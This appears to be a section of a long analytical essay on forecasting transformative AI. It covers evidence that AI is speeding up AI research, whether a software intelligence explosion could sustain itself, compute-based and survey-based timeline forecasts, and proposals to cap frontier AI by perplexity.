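In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over all software research while the number of chips stays fixed. They concluded that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI. They explain that their simulation covers software in more detail than the 2023 model did but leaves out partial automation, so it cannot show how gradual the transition to full automation would be.

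Software has provided about half of recent progress, so making three years of progress in one year would require six years' worth of software improvement. Forethought estimates that software improves twofold about every six months, which would make this a 4,000-fold gain. Yet even ten years of progress in one year would put AI only nine years ahead of the old trend, just below AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

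### Code written and progress made

AI companies have published figures on their own use of AI, and the most impressive ones measure activity. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a program can be longer without being better.

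Researchers' own estimates are lower. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a METR survey of technical workers cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much. People are not very good at judging this, and a 2025 METR trial found that AI actually made experienced programmers slower.

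Tests of particular research skills give mixed results. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But the task has a fixed goal and a computer can measure success, which makes it much easier than deciding what to work on.

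Anthropic also tested the models' judgement at 129 moments, chosen because the researcher had made a bad decision. Given the work up to that point, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, chosen because the researcher had made a good decision, the models suggested a better one only about 20 percent of the time. AI could therefore already be useful as a second opinion without being ready to direct research.

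METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration is much less certain, and other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

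Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code and its researchers thought they were four times as productive, but AI made its models improve less than twice as fast. Some of the difference is probably due to exaggeration and some to waiting. Anthropic found that people could not review code quickly enough once AI wrote most of it.

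The compute bottleneck is also hard to estimate from these figures. In the production function above, a fourfold increase in research labour produces a 1.7-fold speed-up if ρ is about −0.7, and no amount of extra labour could then make progress more than 2.7 times as fast. But if researchers overestimated and the true increase was threefold, the same speed-up fits ρ = 0, which has no ceiling. A modest survey error could therefore obscure whether the speed-up is already near its limit or could continue indefinitely as labour grows.

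Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is evidence against a very low limit on that acceleration, but outsiders cannot check it because parts of METR's report are redacted.

Even Anthropic's own figure for how much AI was speeding up its research was close to the threshold in its safety policy. That threshold is reached when AI has made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In a public report in August 2026, the company said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from the private version of the report that one main indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)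 agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its policy by November.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can double the speed of research without starting an explosion. The acceleration sustains itself only if it would continue with no additional people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers:

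return to research × research gain per point of AI ability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The first number is equivalent to r, which they take to be 1. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must at least double research effort, which works out to an increase of about 15 percent per point.

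They then compared this with Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI made engineers four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. A rise of 15 percent per point would have required more than a ninefold increase. They concluded in September that the acceleration was not yet sustaining itself, although each point of ability seemed to be becoming more valuable.

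The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would pass it. But fourfold is probably too high, and Gundlach's results suggest that the return to research could be well below 1 on fixed hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already heavily optimised. The agents found some improvements cheaply but had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the huge speed-ups in Anthropic's test depend partly on a starting program with a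 lot of room for improvement.

### How a gradual speed-up could become a jump

As Christiano expected, AI is speeding up research before it can do all of it. This favours a gradual start, because each system is developed with faster research than the last. The end of the process could be more abrupt. If people still do 10 percent of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good AI is at the rest. At 1 percent the limit is 100 times, and at zero people no longer limit the speed. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up research more than automating all the others, even if AI takes over one task at a time.

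Automating the last research tasks that people do would produce a jump only if AI were already extremely fast at the other tasks and had enough chips for experiments. The parameter ρ measures how easily research labor can substitute for compute. With ρ at −0.2, for example, limited compute would keep research below 32 times today's speed even after people were no longer involved. Companies can also anticipate some of these limits because they know which work their staff still have to do.

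Alternatively, progress could accelerate in short bursts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed, and then progress slows until AI can help with something else. A company might go through several such bursts without an explosion.

A burst of this kind could still lead to a broader advance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying only to improve its test scores might discover an algorithm that learns efficiently and keeps updating the model while people use it. This resembles the continual learning that Patel thought today's models lacked. Research would have sped up gradually for years, but the new ability could reach many jobs at once.

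## What each view means for forecasting

In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers two questions about when machines would be able to do all human work, and the answers were about 70 years apart. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 774 researchers who answered gave a combined forecast of 2116, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

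Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because AI Impacts told the researchers to consider only feasibility. It also told them to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The earlier questions may explain more. Before the researchers estimated when every occupation could be automated, they had to do the same for four occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and then think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone picturing a surgeon probably imagines more obstacles than someone who reads the words "every task".

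The forecast for full automation had been 2164 a year earlier, so it is not very stable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, had already found a gap between the two questions. Its respondents expected full automation in 122 years, much later than the date by which they expected AI to be able to do every task.

A small change in the share of human tasks that AI must be able to do can move the forecast date by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answers gave even odds that AI could do 90 percent of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50, so the last nine percentage points added 25 years. A forecast for "human-level AI" means little unless the forecaster specifies how many tasks count, whether they include physical work, how much the AI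 may cost and whether it must be in use.

### Multiplying the chances of many steps

Some forecasters break the event into steps and multiply their chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. They required AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they took this to mean AI already in use on a large scale. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

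| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
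| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | 0.4% |

The right-hand column shows how much the forecast depends on the definition. The estimate is 24 percent, well within the judges' range, if the algorithms only have to exist and learn quickly. It falls to about 1 percent if the definition also requires low costs, robots and mass production.

Multiplying gives a badly wrong answer if the forecaster ignores how the steps depend on each other. Suppose that AI progress is either easy or hard, with even odds, and that each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of success if it is easy and 30 percent if it is hard. Any one step then has a 60 percent chance. Ten independent steps at 60 percent would all succeed only 0.6 percent of the time. But the steps share a cause, so the true chance is

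0.5 × 0.9^10 + 0.5 × 0.3^10 ≈ 17%

which is almost 30 times as high. A forecaster can still get this answer by multiplying, as long as the chances rise along the way. The first success makes it more likely that progress is easy, so the second step has a 75 percent chance, the third 84 percent and the fourth 88 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem and say they avoided it. For example, they assumed that a world with AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They also thought AGI would make war and regulation more likely, which lowers the product. That is a fair use of conditional probabilities, but they were pessimistic about how much AI would speed up hardware progress. Anyone who expects capable AI to help design chips and robots should give the later steps higher probabilities than they did.

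Their lowest probability, 16 percent for low running costs, depends mostly on how much computing a brain does. They put it at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, whereas Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. Assuming an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the work of one person would cost $250,000 an hour at the bottom of their range and $2.50 at Carlsmith's figure. Their hardware forecast looks reasonable. They expected at most a 100-fold improvement in 15 years, and chips that become 30 percent more cost-effective each year would improve about 50-fold. Raising the chance of low running costs from 16 to 90 percent would still leave their overall probability at 2.2 percent, so no single mistake explains the whole disagreement.

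### What to watch

Someone who expects abilities to accumulate should forecast mostly by extending trends, but trends change. Around the time reasoning models arrived, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster, so a score four years away at the old pace was about two years away at the new one.

Forecasting a date from a trend also requires an endpoint. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used to forecast with METR's time horizons. Its first milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, however, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

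They now prefer to extrapolate from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1 and estimate how long it takes to double. If engineers are now twice as fast and the target is 17 times as fast, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 16, which is four doublings, or two years if each takes six months. The endpoint is easier to interpret than a time horizon, though companies still have to measure the uplift honestly.

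Forecasting separate milestones suits anyone who thinks AI will remain uneven, because each milestone can have its own date. The 2016 survey asked about 32 of them. A forecaster who has dated many milestones can find out early whether the forecasts are generally too slow or too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in this way in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted. By July 2026, a preliminary update had raised that figure to about 75 percent.

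Neither method works well for a missing insight. If somebody has a constant chance h of finding it each year, the chance that it arrives within n years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

With h at 5 percent, the insight has even odds of arriving within about 13.5 years. If ten years pass without it, it still has even odds of arriving within the next 13.5, because no progress was accumulating. A forecaster who accepts Byrnes's view should therefore not treat a decade without the insight as evidence of slow progress. Such a decade might be a reason to lower h, but the best evidence would be a new kind of algorithm that starts to work on small problems.

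If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasters should track adoption through what customers pay for AI, how much of their work it does without supervision and how quickly firms reorganise around it. These figures are a better guide to the economy than any test score. But they can lag far behind what AI companies have built for their own use, so they would give poor early warning of automated AI research. The AI Futures Project added revenue to its methods in August, which shows that adoption data can also help people who expect a threshold.

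### Forecasts based on computing power

A hardware forecast estimates how much compute is needed to train human-level AI, and then when somebody will be able to afford it. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used biology to guess how much compute would be needed. These "biological anchors" ranged from the computing a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP, to the computing done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. Others, based on how much training an artificial network as large as the brain might need, fell in between. After allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending, Cotra estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved that date to around 2040.

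If the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, the wait is

years = log(compute needed / compute now) / log g

Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and with no help from better algorithms, the waits would be:

| Compute needed | Fourfold growth a year | Twofold growth a year | 1.3-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 8 years | 16 years | 41 years |
| 10^35 FLOP | 16 years | 32 years | 85 years |
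| 10^41 FLOP | 26 years | 52 years | 138 years |

The first column assumes that training compute keeps doubling about every six months, the historical rate reported in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The last column assumes that companies stop raising their budgets and rely on chips becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The timing depends heavily on both spending and algorithms. If better algorithms also tripled the value of each FLOP every year, 10^35 would be nine years away at the historical rate instead of 16.

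GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the lowest anchor, a childhood's worth of computing, and was not human-level, so that much compute was not enough with the methods of the time. Byrnes would choose an even lower requirement. On his view, sufficient hardware has existed for years, so a forecast of when hardware will be sufficient has no future date to predict.

Companies are still adding compute quickly. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic, though other companies might build it and rent it to them. A developer whose share of the world's chips is rising can expand its training runs faster than the total stock grows, but only for a while.

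Limited electricity could slow the growth of AI compute. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, and that AI would account for three quarters of the increase. The equivalent of 15 million H100s drawing 1,000 watts each uses about 130 terawatt-hours a year. Starting from that level, AI's electricity use would grow about fourfold in five years. Assuming chips also did 40 percent more work per unit of energy each year, total AI compute would grow about 21-fold, or a bit less than twofold a year, after roughly tripling in 2025. The projection could be too low, since companies have strong reasons to find more power, but it is hard to reconcile with five more years of tripling.

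How much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI depends on where software progress comes from. Suppose that growing compute and better software each provide half of all progress, and that compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves its contribution. If software keeps improving as before, total progress falls by a quarter, and an ability that was four years away takes 5.3 years. If software progress also halves, because researchers need ever larger training runs to find and use new algorithms, the ability takes eight years. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make the longer delay more plausible.

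In February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress before counting any help from AI. In November they and their colleagues thought that AI's help had put the *AI 2027* scenario's acceleration five months ahead of schedule. These views are compatible because they judged the level of measured abilities to be behind schedule in February and the speed-up from AI to be ahead of schedule in November.

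### Forecasts from late 2026

The most prominent forecasts of November 2026 look more contradictory than they are, because they date different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
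| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

In a post on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues defined their first event, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only even odds of happening before 2029.

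The change was mainly due to the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Under Kokotajlo's own model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent. The definition had not changed since August, so this shift came from evidence.

The group then extrapolated the new data in several ways. Extending recent gains in "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good research directions, gave July or September 2027. Extending the rising share of Anthropic's research that AI automates gave late 2027, and researchers' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because many of the fastest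 futures had been growing too quickly to match both figures.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use figures from Anthropic. An error in the company's data, or in METR's reading of it, would affect nearly all of them. Agreement between forecasters isn't independent evidence either. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many of them revising their dates in response to that one METR report.

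Dwarkesh Patel also relied on METR when he changed his mind on 13 November, but he had another argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) treats mathematics as a preview of AI research. Toby Ord, a philosopher, had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of coming up with powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, where companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models better, even without a deep theory of why it works. He thinks anyone persistent enough could find many improvements by connecting existing ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did.

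This is a good argument for faster progress on well-defined problems. It is weaker on deciding which problems to work on, because models only occasionally did this better than Anthropic's researchers, except when the researcher had already made a mistake. Patel also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. If the odds kept rising at that rate, Claude would lead 90 percent by about February 2027. But the remaining work would be whatever AI had found hardest, so Claude's share could easily level off before then.

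In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still says that weak learning limits the productivity of today's models, and he calls it "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he used to forecast continual learning separately, and now he expects AI to automate AI research first and compress a great deal of progress into a year, which could supply the abilities that are still missing. In the table of ten steps, one early success would then raise the chances of many later ones.

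Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees mainly about that compression. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November, Erdil says the evidence does not justify much confidence in a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, which might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil and Kokotajlo were estimating when the same event would happen, so the gap between Erdil's 20 percent and Kokotajlo's more than 50 percent is a real disagreement. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because evidence four times as likely with an explosion coming as without one would move Erdil from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds, Kokotajlo's lower limit. A reliable measurement of how far AI labour can replace compute in research might provide evidence that strong.

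Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, which may include physical work and seems to require changes across the whole economy. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which depended on simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as on more horsepower. Erdil's date seems to have moved earlier since then, but someone could still accept both Patel's forecast for expert-level AI and Erdil's for full automation without contradiction.

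A median can also combine two quite different futures. If an intelligence explosion would soon lead to full automation, Erdil's forecasts imply about a 10 percent chance of full automation each year until 2029, then only about 4 percent a year until 2040. So if there is no explosion by 2029, his median should shift later, to about 2046 assuming the lower rate continues, even if AI has improved exactly as he expected.

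### Limiting AI by perplexity

A law can apply to "human-level AI" only if somebody can tell when a system has reached it, so regulators have looked for a measurable threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such rules are based on the assumption that AI improves mainly through larger runs of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already getting better results by letting models reason for longer, and a threshold for training compute does not count the computation used for that reasoning.

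In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring the result of pretraining instead of its size. If L is a model's average error per token, measured in natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict well. He also wanted companies to adopt common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

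Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this part of a broader proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could relax the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke it.

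Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for rules. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A company that halves the compute it needs can stay under a compute limit, but its model's perplexity still falls.

The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that models can become more capable while their perplexity barely changes. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's data show that its models' perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell sharply up to GPT-6.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, including its reasoning models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and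 o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, that gap equals about a 30-fold gain in efficiency.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone as a limit. He argued that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Companies could also game a loss limit, and they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

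Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores did (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to whatever the cap still allowed.

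Comparing companies' models is difficult too. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the perplexity even if two models predict text equally well. A regulator could measure error per byte of text instead, but would still need test documents that no company had used in training. A regulator also could not tell from a model's perplexity what the model can do. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

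The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government start with a simpler rule, a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. Officials would not have to choose a number in advance, but they would still need a way to tell whether a company was improving its models. The pause would also cover gains from reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit misses. Neither rule would necessarily catch the kind of AI Byrnes expects, because a small group could develop it on ordinary hardware, and a program that does not predict text has no perplexity to measure.
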